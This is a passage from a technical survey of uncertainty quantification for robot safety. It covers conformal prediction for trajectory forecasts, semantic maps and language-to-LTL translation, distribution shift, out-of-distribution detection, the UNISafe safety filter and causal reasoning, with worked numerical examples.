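Discs around a single predicted path work badly when several distinct futures are plausible. Suppose a robot waits at a junction, and a person will pass either 2 m to its left or 2 m to its right. A program that predicts the average of the two paths puts the person where the robot is standing. If the person stays within 0.3 m of whichever path they take, the region around that average needs a radius of about 2.3 m, which includes the robot's position. The monitor therefore can't confirm the distance rule, although the robot is in no danger.

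A better forecaster returns both paths. For each calibration recording, the software finds the largest error along each forecast path and uses the smaller of the two as the score. It compares whole paths because picking the closer path at each second would count a person who jumps from the left path to the right one as well predicted. The region now consists of two narrow tubes, and the rule has to hold for both. The rule's margin is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.4 m on either side.

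This can still fail for rare behaviour. If only one person in twenty turns right and the forecaster never predicts it, a region with 90% coverage can miss every right turn. Separate thresholds for each kind of movement, like those Marques and colleagues use for contact modes, prevent this if the recordings contain enough right turns.

The monitor can also report a verdict for each predicted future instead of only the worst verdict. If the rule holds when the person turns left and is undecided when they turn right, the robot can wait a second to see which way they turn. Ignoring the less likely path is riskier, because the forecaster may give a right turn a 10% chance when the real chance is 30%. That probability may also depend on what the robot does, which only a causal model can represent.

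### When the map has the wrong label

The robot may also be wrong about what is around it. Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, study a robot that must keep a different distance from each class of object: 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees. If the robot mistakes a person for a tree, it will apply a minimum distance of 0.5 m instead of 4 m.

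The robot builds a grid map from depth and camera images. For every cell, the map stores a probability for each possible label, including free space. To calibrate these probabilities, Sundarsingh and colleagues drive the robot through simulated environments where they know every label. Each environment gets one score, equal to one minus the lowest probability the map ever assigned to the true label of any cell the robot had measured. In a new environment, each cell gets a prediction set of labels, and the planner uses the label in that set that requires the robot to stay farthest away. If this leaves no path to the goal, the robot explores near the uncertain cells and plans again.

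Errors in an object's position affect the environment's score in the same way as errors in its class. If the map puts a tree one cell too far to the left, it assigns a high probability of being free to a cell that contains part of the tree, which raises the score. The planner also adds the width of a cell, 1 m in the simulation, to every required distance.

The guarantee doesn't account for localisation error, because Sundarsingh and colleagues assume the robot knows its position exactly, both when it builds the map and when it measures its distance from a cell. They also assume the sensor covers all directions and gets a reading from every cell in range, so a cell without a reading counts as free. A crate hidden behind a panel breaks this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

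The tests used 50 environments for calibration and 61 for evaluation. One comparison planner treated the most likely label as correct, and another built prediction sets from the map's probabilities without calibrating them.

| Planner | Requested probability | Environments with every true label covered | Successful missions | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | none | 10% | 66% | 48.9 m |
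| Uncalibrated sets | 85% | 35% | 75% | 62.5 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 95% | 58% | 93% | 69.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 85% | 87% | 95% | 69.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93% | 98% | 74.7 m |

Most failures of the comparison planners involved a person partly hidden by trees. The map labelled the cell "tree", and the robot was too close by the time it recognised the person. The conformal set for such a cell contained "tree", "person" and "free". Missions succeeded more often than the conformal sets contained the true label of every cell in the map, because a missing label causes harm only if the robot passes near that cell and the true class requires more distance.

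In the two rows with the same average path length, 69.7 m, the uncalibrated planner succeeded in 93% of missions and the conformal one in 95%, a difference of about one mission. Most of the safety in this test therefore seems to come from extra caution, which developers could also get by setting a higher probability for the uncalibrated planner. Calibration lets them determine how much caution they need. Without it, a target of 85% covered all the labels in only 35% of environments.

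The proof requires the lowest probability over every path the robot could take, and the software approximates that minimum with ten random paths per environment. Coverage stayed close to 90% whether the software used one path or twenty. Coverage fell to 80% when the number and positions of the trees varied and the light changed to dusk or dawn, although 93% of those missions succeeded.

For a real robot outdoors, Sundarsingh and colleagues report only path lengths, which rose from 24.4 m when the requested guarantee was 90% to 25.8 m when it was 99%. The calibration data came from the same 50 simulated environments. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 calibration environments, so 50 would have been too few even if they had matched the real site.

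### When the rule itself is wrong

A path can satisfy a rule by a wide margin and still be wrong if the rule doesn't match what the person asked for. HERACLEs starts from a prewritten temporal-logic formula, but most people give instructions in ordinary language. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats translating an instruction into LTL as another uncertain step.

Their system builds the formula one symbol at a time. A symbol is either an operator, such as "eventually", or a statement about the robot, such as "the robot picks up box 1". At each step, the software queries a language model ten times for the next symbol, discards invalid answers and merges synonyms. A symbol's confidence score is the share of the remaining answers that match it. This works even with models whose providers hide the token probabilities.

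If the prediction set contains one symbol, the system adds it to the formula. If it contains several, a second language model produces its own set, and the system keeps only the symbols in both. If more than one is left, a person chooses. As in KnowNo, each calibration instruction has a single score, based on the lowest confidence that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step. The guarantee therefore covers the whole formula, provided the person answers correctly.

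Sundarsingh and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, and calibrated their system on 200 instructions for deliveries and similar errands. They tested it on other instructions of the same kind and on unfamiliar kinds, such as relaying messages or greeting people.

| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Formulas with human help | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Formulas with human help |
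|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

The second model removed the need for most questions to a person. Without it, success rates on familiar tasks were similar, but 30% to 36.5% of formulas needed human help. Without any prediction sets, GPT-4o's top choice for each symbol gave the right formula in 87.4% of cases. On unfamiliar tasks, the system made many more mistakes but asked for help only slightly more often. The right symbol was usually missing from one or both models' sets, so nothing triggered a question.

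Many of the mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o produced a formula that requires the robot to be at the monument at all times, including before it sets off. The correct formula requires it to stay only from the moment it takes the picture. A robot that starts elsewhere can't satisfy the wrong version, so a planner would report a failure. Other errors produce a wrong rule that the robot can follow, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

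Some instructions have more than one reasonable meaning. For example, "Avoid going to region 5 until you reach street 4 while delivering pass 4" leaves open whether the delivery may start before the robot reaches the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues labelled one reading as correct in their data. The guarantee covers agreement with those labels, so a user who means something else can get the wrong rule more often than the target allows.

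### Checking predicates in an imagined future

The forecasts above predict positions. A robot with a learned world model can also simulate actions before taking them, but the model's internal representation doesn't explicitly include whether the tray would be in the bay.

Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *EV-WM*, add a second network that translates the imagined code into predicates, such as whether an object has moved, a drawer is open or a bottle is on a rack. The training labels come from a simulator, which knows the true state. A verifier then scores each imagined future:

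score = task progress + 0.5 × consistency with the task's rules + 0.25 × physical plausibility − 0.1 × uncertainty.

The planner tries many action sequences and prefers those that have a high score and a predicted code close to the goal's. The uncertainty term lowers the score when the network's predicate predictions are uncertain. This term isn't a calibrated probability, and its weight is small enough that strong apparent progress can outweigh it.

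On simulated household tasks, the verifier almost always ranked successful action sequences above unsuccessful ones, with an area under the curve of 0.994, where 1 is perfect. In 89.5% of cases, the planner found a sequence that scored higher than a human demonstration. But when the simulator carried out the planner's choices, only 75 of 100 attempts succeeded, compared with 87 when the robot replayed the demonstrations. A version that departed from the demonstration only when the score was clearly better succeeded in 88.

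This probably happens because a planner searching for high scores also finds sequences that the verifier wrongly rates as good. A verifier can be accurate on ordinary sequences but much less accurate on the ones a planner selects. Developers who want a conformal guarantee for imagined predicates should therefore calibrate on sequences the planner has chosen.

Success also depends on the balance between the verifier and the original planning objective. In a simulated maze, the best of four settings raised the success rate from 90% to 94%, while the worst lowered it to 84%. For placing a bottle on a rack, a separately trained program proposed the movements. Its top-ranked proposal succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts, and letting the verifier choose between the top proposals and the demonstration raised this to 97. In the household tasks, Wang and colleagues tested sequences of only 20 actions,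 all in simulation.

### How far ahead to imagine

Each imagined step starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, by Wang (2026), estimates how many steps a world model can predict before its error exceeds a chosen tolerance. The predicted error after H steps is

error(H) = δ × (1 + e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^((H−1)λ)),

where δ is the typical error of one step and λ is the rate at which small errors grow. With δ = 0.05, λ = 0 and a tolerance of 0.3, the robot can imagine six steps. With λ = 0.2, each step magnifies earlier errors by about 22%, and the limit falls to four.

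The formula relies on estimates, so conformal prediction checks it against real rollouts. The score for each calibration case is the smallest factor, never below 1, by which the error curve must be multiplied so that the calculated limit doesn't exceed the true limit, the number of steps for which the model actually stayed accurate. This factor was 1 in all 50 of Wang's tests, so the formula needed no correction. Since the calculated limit never exceeded the true one in 50 independent tests, the true rate of such violations is below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The calculated limit was typically two-thirds of the true one.

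The method also needs less calibration data when the world model has a symmetry built in. For example, rotating a table and everything on it doesn't change how the objects slide, so a model with this symmetry should make equally large errors in every direction. In a simulated 3D task, calibrating such a model in one direction gave valid limits in all the directions tested. An ordinary model exceeded its limits in 40% of cases after calibration in one direction and in 11% after calibration in four.

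These tests covered horizons of at most eight steps, and a filter had already removed 25 of the 75 test cases as unstable. The tolerance is also a distance in the model's internal encoding, which has no fixed relation to metres, so a robot can't subtract it from the distance rule's 0.2 m margin. Wang found no clear benefit from using the limits to space a planner's intermediate goals, though the experiment had only ten runs.

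World models can also learn to assign more uncertainty to the distant future. *Learning to Be Uncertain* trains one on video with an objective that makes its predicted variance grow with the horizon. Larger variance for later frames is sensible, but checking whether it is large enough still requires calibration data.

### A safety probability from camera images

For some tasks, a robot can predict safety directly, without using predicates. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) estimate the probability that a vehicle will be safe a given number of frames later, using only its recent images and control commands. They tested the method on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small real car on a two-lane track, where "safe" means being in the right-hand lane.

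Some of the predictors compute an answer directly from the images, while others first forecast future observations and then evaluate them. Forecasting observations helped most with the racing car, where the best predictor that did so had an F1 score of 89% at 120 frames, compared with 81% for the best direct one. It did not improve F1 with the real car.

Yes-or-no safety predictions became unreliable when made far ahead. For the racing car, even the predictor with the best F1 score misclassified 18% of unsafe outcomes as safe at 60 frames ahead and 36% at 180. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting the probability of safety. After calibration, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was below 5 percentage points for every racing car predictor, but ranged from 3 to 24 points for the real car at 90 frames.

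They then use conformal prediction to bound the remaining error. The software sorts the predictions into bins, draws random samples from each bin, and compares the average predicted probability with the share of safe outcomes. At a target of 95%, the bounds held in 96% to 99% of test cases. The bounds averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the real car. These figures are for predictions only 18 frames ahead.

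The bound applies to the average of a bin, not to a single prediction, although Mao and colleagues describe the resulting interval as containing the true probability of safety. The average can be exactly right while the prediction for one situation is badly wrong, as with the program that gives every bay a 0.9 probability of being clear. A robot could use the bound to estimate how many of its trips will go wrong, but not to decide that a particular manoeuvre is safe.

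The prediction also covers only one future frame. A car that crosses the line after 30 frames and is back in its lane by frame 60 counts as safe at frame 60, even though it broke the rule "always stay in the lane". Mao and colleagues leave temporal-logic rules to future work. Developers could start by labelling each recording by whether the car stayed in its lane throughout, so that the prediction would cover the whole stretch of driving.

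## What happens when the world differs from the calibration data?

A conformal bound on a map or a forecast is calibrated on recorded cases, and its coverage guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with them. This can fail because the robot works somewhere new, because people react to it, or because its planner picks the plans that prediction errors make look best. Coverage can then fall far below the nominal 90%, often with no sign of it in the prediction sets.

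### New surroundings

Suppose developers calibrate clear(bay) on photos, 80% of them taken in daylight and 20% at dusk. The sets contain the right answer for 95% of the daylight photos and 70% of the dusk ones, so overall coverage is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

In winter, 70% of the deliveries take place at dusk. The VLM and the threshold are the same as before, but coverage is now

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775,

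so the sets miss the right answer more than twice as often.

This is a covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the relation between an image and its label does not. That relation can also change. For example, if someone fits side panels that can hide a crate, the same image of an apparently empty bay becomes weaker evidence that the bay is clear.

### People who react to the robot

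If developers record how people walk past a slow robot, the bound they get applies to people near a slow robot. If the planner uses this bound to drive faster or closer, people may behave differently, and then the recordings no longer match their behavior. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, because the plan is based on a bound that should itself reflect how people react to the plan.

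In one simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, more strongly the closer the car came. The forecasting program ignored this reaction. A bound calibrated on pedestrians who did not react had a radius of about 0.54 distance units, and its coverage was close to zero when the pedestrian reacted.

Recalibrating after every change of plan didn't prevent the problem. The car started with a very large safety distance, so it hardly disturbed the pedestrian, and the measured errors were small. The next plan used the small bound calculated from these errors, and the car passed much closer. Coverage again dropped to near zero, and recovered only after the bound had settled.

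A miss here means that the pedestrian left the forecast region. This does not necessarily mean a collision, because the simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car, but a real person might step into the car's path. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) studies the same effect with two and three simulated agents and reports that repeated recalibration improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

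### Plans chosen for their errors

The planner can break exchangeability even if nothing outside the robot changes. Suppose ten routes past a person have the same true clearance. The robot forecasts the clearance on each, with independent errors, and subtracts a margin large enough to cover the error in 90% of forecasts. On a route picked at random, the margin would be sufficient 90% of the time, but the planner picks the route with the largest forecast clearance, which is the one with the most optimistic error. The margin is then sufficient only if it covers all ten errors, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. With 100 routes, the probability is less than 0.01%.

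Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that use visual world models, estimates its size. If N candidates are about equally good and their errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chosen one looks better than it is by about

σ × √(2 ln N).

For 100 routes and σ = 0.1 m, the formula gives 0.30 m, slightly more than the exact average of 0.25 m. An error that affects all candidates equally does no harm because it doesn't change the choice. The formula assumes a fixed list of candidates, but many planners generate new ones close to the best so far.

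*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) measured the loss of coverage on two benchmark optimisation problems. A 90% conformal margin worked on random inputs, but at the solutions the optimiser returned, coverage was below 90% in 26 of 30 runs and as low as 17%. Random points equally close to the constraint limit didn't show the same loss, so the cause was the optimiser's selection of points rather than the difficulty of points near the limit. Coverage recovered when the objective no longer pushed the optimiser towards the limit.

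The optimiser's curse may also explain the failures of the EV-WM planner. Calibrating on the plans it chooses helps, but the new margin then changes which plans it chooses, the same circularity that arises with people.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A robot could at least check whether a scene resembles its training data. Out-of-distribution detectors compute a novelty score, usually in one of three ways:

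- **Feature distance:** a neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance to the nearest training images. If the network ignores the detail that matters, such as a thin cable on the floor, the distance stays small.
- **Ensemble disagreement:** several networks learn the same task from different random starting points. They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, but they can also share a mistake.
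- **Reconstruction error:** a network learns to compress familiar images and rebuild them. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, although a plain new object may be easy to rebuild.

Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold. With 99 familiar scenes and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. Another familiar scene then has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm.

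The guarantee doesn't cover novel scenes, because the calibration data contain none. A detector that outputs random numbers could also keep false alarms to 5%, but it would miss 95% of novel scenes.

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when novelty is rare. Suppose 1% of scenes are novel and the detector catches 80% of them. Out of 10,000 scenes:

| Scenes | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
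| 100 novel | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 familiar | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. If 10% of scenes were novel, 64% of alarms would be correct. A robot that calls a person at every alarm would soon annoy them, so a less disruptive first response, such as slowing down, makes more sense.

### Keeping a robot where its world model works

An alarm can also come too late, when the robot is already moving too fast to stop. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, which is designed to steer a robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

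UNISafe uses a neural world model to predict the internal code that would result from each possible action. A classifier trained on labelled failures then estimates from the code whether the result is a failure. Such a model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one example, the data contained no case of a car entering a forbidden area. When the model simulated the car driving in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place instead. The predicted code resembled the training data, so checking the code alone would not have raised an alarm.

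Seo and colleagues instead measure uncertainty about each step, meaning a code together with an action. Five or ten small networks each predict the next code as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The software computes the entropy of the combined prediction, a measure of how spread out it is, and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions. This removes the noise that all the networks expect and leaves their disagreement. For two networks with equal standard deviations s and means that differ by d, the result is

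−ln[½ × (1 + e^(−d²/4s²))].

If two networks predict block positions 2 cm apart, each with an estimated error of 1 cm, the uncertainty is 0.38. If each has an estimated error of 5 cm, the uncertainty is only 0.02, because the 2 cm difference is small compared with the error.

The conformal threshold is calibrated on whole recorded runs because the steps within a run are not exchangeable. The experiment with a real arm playing Jenga used 30 calibration runs. Each run's score was the uncertainty that 90% of its steps stayed below, and the threshold was the 28th smallest score. A new run of the same kind therefore has at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps are below the threshold. For runs of equal length, this allows false alarms on up to 19% of steps. Scoring each run by its highest uncertainty limited false alarms more strictly, but it raised the threshold so much that the detector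 missed many novel steps.

UNISafe then treats ignorance as a kind of failure. It defines a safety margin as the smaller of two numbers, one from the failure classifier and one that turns negative when uncertainty exceeds the threshold. From this margin, it learns the value of every state:

value(state) = min[margin(state), max over actions of value(next state)].

A negative value means the robot will fail or reach an unfamiliar state whatever it does. Before each action, the filter predicts the value of the next state. If the value is too low, a fallback controller takes over. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot stops and asks for help.

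### What the UNISafe tests found

The first tests used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. After training on 1,000 safe runs and 50 random ones, the uncertainty-aware filter kept the car from hitting a round obstacle from 82% of 181 difficult starting positions, compared with 63% for a filter based only on known failures. Over all roughly 10,000 starting positions, the two filters performed about equally, at 97% and 98%. They also classified states equally well when the training data included 500 or more random runs, so accounting for uncertainty helped mainly when data were scarce. Seo and colleagues also used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the test area, which a real robot with only a camera couldn't do.

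In a second simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results over 1,000 starts were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, simpler disagreement measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

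The simpler measure, which doesn't subtract the expected noise, had the fewest failures, but it was so cautious that the arm often ran out of time. Seo and colleagues nevertheless credit their own measure with the lowest failure rate.

The Jenga test had the clearest result. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures. Every replay was of a failed game, so the test can't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a successful one. All the towers also had the same layout. With other layouts, the system could at best recognise that they were unfamiliar and stop.

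The guarantee behind these results covers only false alarms in runs like the recorded ones. Once the filter changes the robot's actions, the robot's runs are no longer like the recordings. The fallback controller also learns by searching for actions that look safe, so it may find actions for which all the networks make the same wrong prediction.

### Reweighting a known shift

If developers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can correct for it. The method from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by how common such inputs are in the new setting divided by how common they were during calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain it with two groups whose proportions change, like the daylight and dusk photos. A daylight photo gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and a dusk photo gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The threshold is then the score below which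 90% of the total weight lies. That total includes the new photo's own weight, which is assigned to an infinitely large score. This restores 90% coverage on average.

Weighting reduces the amount of usable data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) cites a common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples: the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 80 daylight and 20 dusk photos, this is 100²/256 ≈ 39, so coverage varies about as much as it would with 39 unweighted photos. Larger weights reduce the effective number further. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), inputs in one small region are 21 times as common as before, and simple bounds then behave as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

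Weighting can't fix every shift. *KMM-CP* (2026) requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same, and every new input to be of a kind that could have occurred during calibration. If no calibration photo shows snow, weighting the photos can't make up for it. The weights are also hard to obtain. Counting daylight and dusk photos is easy, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the difficulty of computing such ratios for inputs with many dimensions, which would include camera images, has limited the method's use in practice.

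### Adapting after each mistake

When nobody knows how conditions will change, the robot can adjust as it goes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced the rule

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − error(t)),

where α is the target error rate, α(t) is the rate used to compute the threshold at step t, and error(t) is 1 if the last set missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set, and a correct set raises it by 0.0005.

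The rule needs no assumption about how the data change. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γ × T).

When α(t) is below zero, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss the correct one, so α(t) never falls below −γ. If α(t) starts at 0.1, the average error over 1,000 steps is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.105/5 = 12.1%.

This controls only the long-run average error. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes the same limitation for a newer adaptive method. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 correct predictions in an empty corridor. By then, α(t) has risen to 0.6 and the prediction sets are very small. If the robot then enters a crowded hall, it could miss more than 130 times in a row before α(t) reaches zero. The average error would still be only 12%, but all the errors would occur in the crowded hall.

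A larger γ shortens such runs but makes the sets swing between too small and too large. With γ = 0.05 and α(t) at 0.1, three misses in a row make the next set include every possible outcome. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), often computes thresholds from only the most recent scores, so that scores from old conditions no longer affect them.

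The robot must also find out whether each prediction was right. It can see a second later where a pedestrian went. But if it decides that a bay is blocked and drives on, it never learns whether the bay was clear.

### Allowing for the worst case

Developers who can't wait for mistakes can enlarge the bound in advance. For people who react, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a limit on how strongly a change of plan can affect a person's path. If κ is the most that a person's path can change for each metre of change in the safety radius, a radius r that is larger than the measured bound q can safely shrink to

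(q + κ × r)/(1 + κ).

In a test with simulated drones, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m instead of 1.31 m. After five rounds, the radius was about 1 m. In the car and pedestrian test, the radius settled at about 0.78 distance units and coverage stayed at its 90% target.

The method needs a first plan that is already safe and new data for every round (1,000 runs with the pedestrian and 200 with the drones). The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3, so it doesn't cover the drone test. The drone test also provides little evidence about safety, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and no collisions occurred with any method. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also used the largest of the five drones' separate bounds, which doesn't guarantee that all five stay within it at once.

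The weakest assumption is probably that small changes in the robot's behavior cause only small changes in people's. Someone may wait for a robot moving at 1.0 m/s and step out in front of one moving at 0.9 m/s. A small change in the robot's plan then has a large effect, and κ would have to be too large to be useful. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies similar robust bounds to motion planning in changed environments.

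An older example of worst-case bounds deals with deliberate attacks. A small, carefully chosen change to an image's pixels can make a classifier take a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, used logical rules to make this harder. Suppose the attacked classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.90, but a separate shape detector is sure that the sign is not an octagon. The rule "every stop sign is an octagon" has a weight w, and each combination of facts that obeys it counts e^w times as much as one that breaks it. The corrected probability is

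0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × e^w),

or 0.67 with the weight of 1.5 that Kang and colleagues used. The correction fails if the attack fools the shape detector too.

COLEP then calibrates with the worst score that any pixel change up to a given size could produce. Under attack, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell below its 90% target on all three image datasets, while COLEP's stayed above it. Kang and colleagues report that the coverage they could prove was up to 14% higher than with an earlier method. Certifying the classifiers took 100,000 random samples. The proof covers only small changes to the pixels, so it doesn't extend to a new kind of obstacle, which changes them far more.

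### Choosing the bound from what the camera sees

Many shifts only change how often familiar conditions occur. If the robot uses a separate threshold for each condition, each threshold keeps its coverage however often that condition occurs. A threshold calibrated on dusk data would therefore have worked in winter too. The robot only has to recognise which condition it is in.

Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, calibrate uncertainty about how a robot will move on slippery ground. Their software, OCULAR, turns a depth image and a labelled camera image into a small map of the ground ahead, which a neural network compresses to six numbers. A decision tree then groups the calibration examples by these numbers, the robot's velocity and its action, and each group gets its own threshold. The groups don't depend on the robot's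 position, so they can be used in a new environment.

In simulation, the robot moved 1.3 times as far on slippery ground as its motion model predicted, apart from random disturbances. The target was 90% on four maps:

| Method | Data from the test map | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | none | 90% | 6% |
| One threshold | yes | 100% | 62–72% |
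| Groups by position | yes | 91% | 93–94% |
| OCULAR | none | 91% | 91–94% |

The single threshold was too small on slippery ground and far too large on normal ground, where its regions had at least 40 times the ideal volume. Regions that large made every plan seem to end in a collision, and the robot completed none of its 120 runs, compared with all 120 when it used OCULAR.

The calibration data must still include the conditions the robot will meet. OCULAR can apply what it measured on one icy road to another, but not to spilled oil if no calibration map had any. It used between 176,000 and 242,000 recorded movements per map. The guarantee covers one step ahead. Marques and Berenson assume that the camera labels are correct and the robot's position is known, and they warn that poor settings for the network or the tree can produce groups with too little coverage.

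### Things the model has no predicate for

All of these methods assume that the right answer is one of the options. If the bay floor slopes and no predicate represents the slope, no prediction set can include it. The tray can then slide into the walkway even if coverage is 100%, with every set containing the correct answer among the available options.

The closest formal treatment, *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025), tests whether a new case has a label that never appeared in the calibration data. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of labels seen exactly once. If 200 objects found in bays include six types that turned up only once, the chance that the next object is of a new type is about 6/200 = 3%. The method reserves part of the permitted error rate for this test, which leaves less for telling the known labels apart.

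This works for a new answer to an existing question, such as "What type of object is this?", but it doesn't reveal that a question is missing. KnowNo's option for an action "not listed here" has the same limitation, since a language model is unlikely to choose it if the scene description leaves out the slope.

Image-based novelty detectors can help detect unfamiliar objects, but they often miss new relations between familiar ones. For example, a tray, a hose and a bay may each appear in thousands of training images. If the tray is resting on the hose, the scene can still get a low novelty score, even though the model has no predicate for "resting on a hose" and the tray may roll away.

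Outcomes are often a better signal that the model lacks a predicate. If set-down fails 5% of the time when all its preconditions hold, and most of the failures happen in one bay, the model is probably missing something about that bay. The software can then propose a new predicate, as VisualPredicator does after failed actions, but only after some trays have fallen. Asking a person doesn't reliably help, because the robot can only phrase its question in the predicates it has. If it asks "Is the bay clear?" about an empty bay with a sloping floor, the person can truthfully answer "yes" and the robot won't learn about the slope.

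## What does causal reasoning add?

A robot's records show what happened after the actions that people or software chose. A planner has to predict what would happen if the robot acted differently, and predictions based on those records can be wrong.

### Seeing slow movement and ordering it

Suppose a tray robot has made 1,000 deliveries. Its operators told it to move slowly with most heavy trays and let it move fast with most light ones.

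| Load | Slow trips | Dropped | Fast trips | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Light | 100 | 1 (1%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| All | 500 | 41 (8.2%) | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |

Moving fast doubles the robot's drop rate for both heavy and light trays. Slow trips still have a higher overall drop rate, 8.2% compared with 5.6% for fast trips, but only because 80% of them carried heavy trays. A program that compares only the overall rates would wrongly recommend moving fast.

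A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here, arrows run from load to speed, from load to dropping, and from speed to dropping. An intervention, written do(slow), sets the speed from outside. It removes the arrow from load to speed and leaves the other two in place. The robot then moves slowly whatever it carries, and half of its trays are heavy:

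P(drop | do(slow)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

P(drop | do(fast)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%.

Adjusting for load therefore recommends caution.

A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened, such as whether a robot that dropped a heavy tray while moving fast would also have dropped it at low speed. Suppose the robot drops 20 out of 100 heavy trays when it moves fast and 10 when it moves slowly. If those 10 are all among the 20, moving slowly would have saved half of the trays that fell at high speed. If the two groups don't overlap, it would have saved all of them. Even a perfect experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so the chance that moving slowly would have saved this tray is between 50% and 100%. To narrow the range, an investigator needs a model of how trays slide and evidence from the trip itself, such as a video.

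### When the graph is wrong

The recommendation depends on whether load affects speed or speed affects load, which the table doesn't show. Suppose operators choose the speed at random, staff add dishes to slow robots as they pass, and someone weighs the tray at the end of the trip. Slow movement then causes heavier loads, which cause drops. In that case, the same 1,000 records would mean that ordering slow movement raises the drop rate from 5.6% to 8.2%, and adjusting for load would hide this effect.

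Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. If careful operators order slow movement more often and also load trays better, some of the apparent benefit of slow movement comes from the loading, and developers cannot adjust for the operators' care if nobody recorded it. They can avoid both problems by choosing the speed with a coin toss on trips where either speed is acceptable. Nothing else then influences the choice, so a plain comparison gives the right answer without a causal graph. However, the robot will drop some extra trays.

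Logical rules can also represent a causal graph. *DeepSWIP* adds interventions and counterfactuals to DeepProbLog-style programs. To compute the effect of do(slow), it would delete the rule for how operators choose the speed, insert "slow" as a fact, and run the usual weighted model count. The count would be exact for the program, but it would be wrong for the real robot if the programmer left out how carefully operators load the trays.

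### Events that unfold without the robot

A robot's action often starts something that continues by itself, such as water heating in a kettle. *ExoPredicator* (ICLR 2026) learns such events as part of a symbolic world model. It combines invented predicates, as in VisualPredicator, with "causal processes". Each process has a condition that starts it, a condition that must stay true while it runs, an effect, a strength and a probability distribution for the delay before the effect.

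For example, a jug fills only while the tap is on and the jug is under it. The jug is full some time later if both stay true, but not if the robot removes it too early. The paper calls the robot's own actions "endogenous" and processes like filling "exogenous", even when the robot starts them. In most work on causality, "exogenous" means variables whose causes are outside the model.

When the delay ends, the process's strength W competes with a weight W_F that favours leaving every predicate as it is. A false predicate then becomes true with probability

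1/(1 + e^(W_F − W)).

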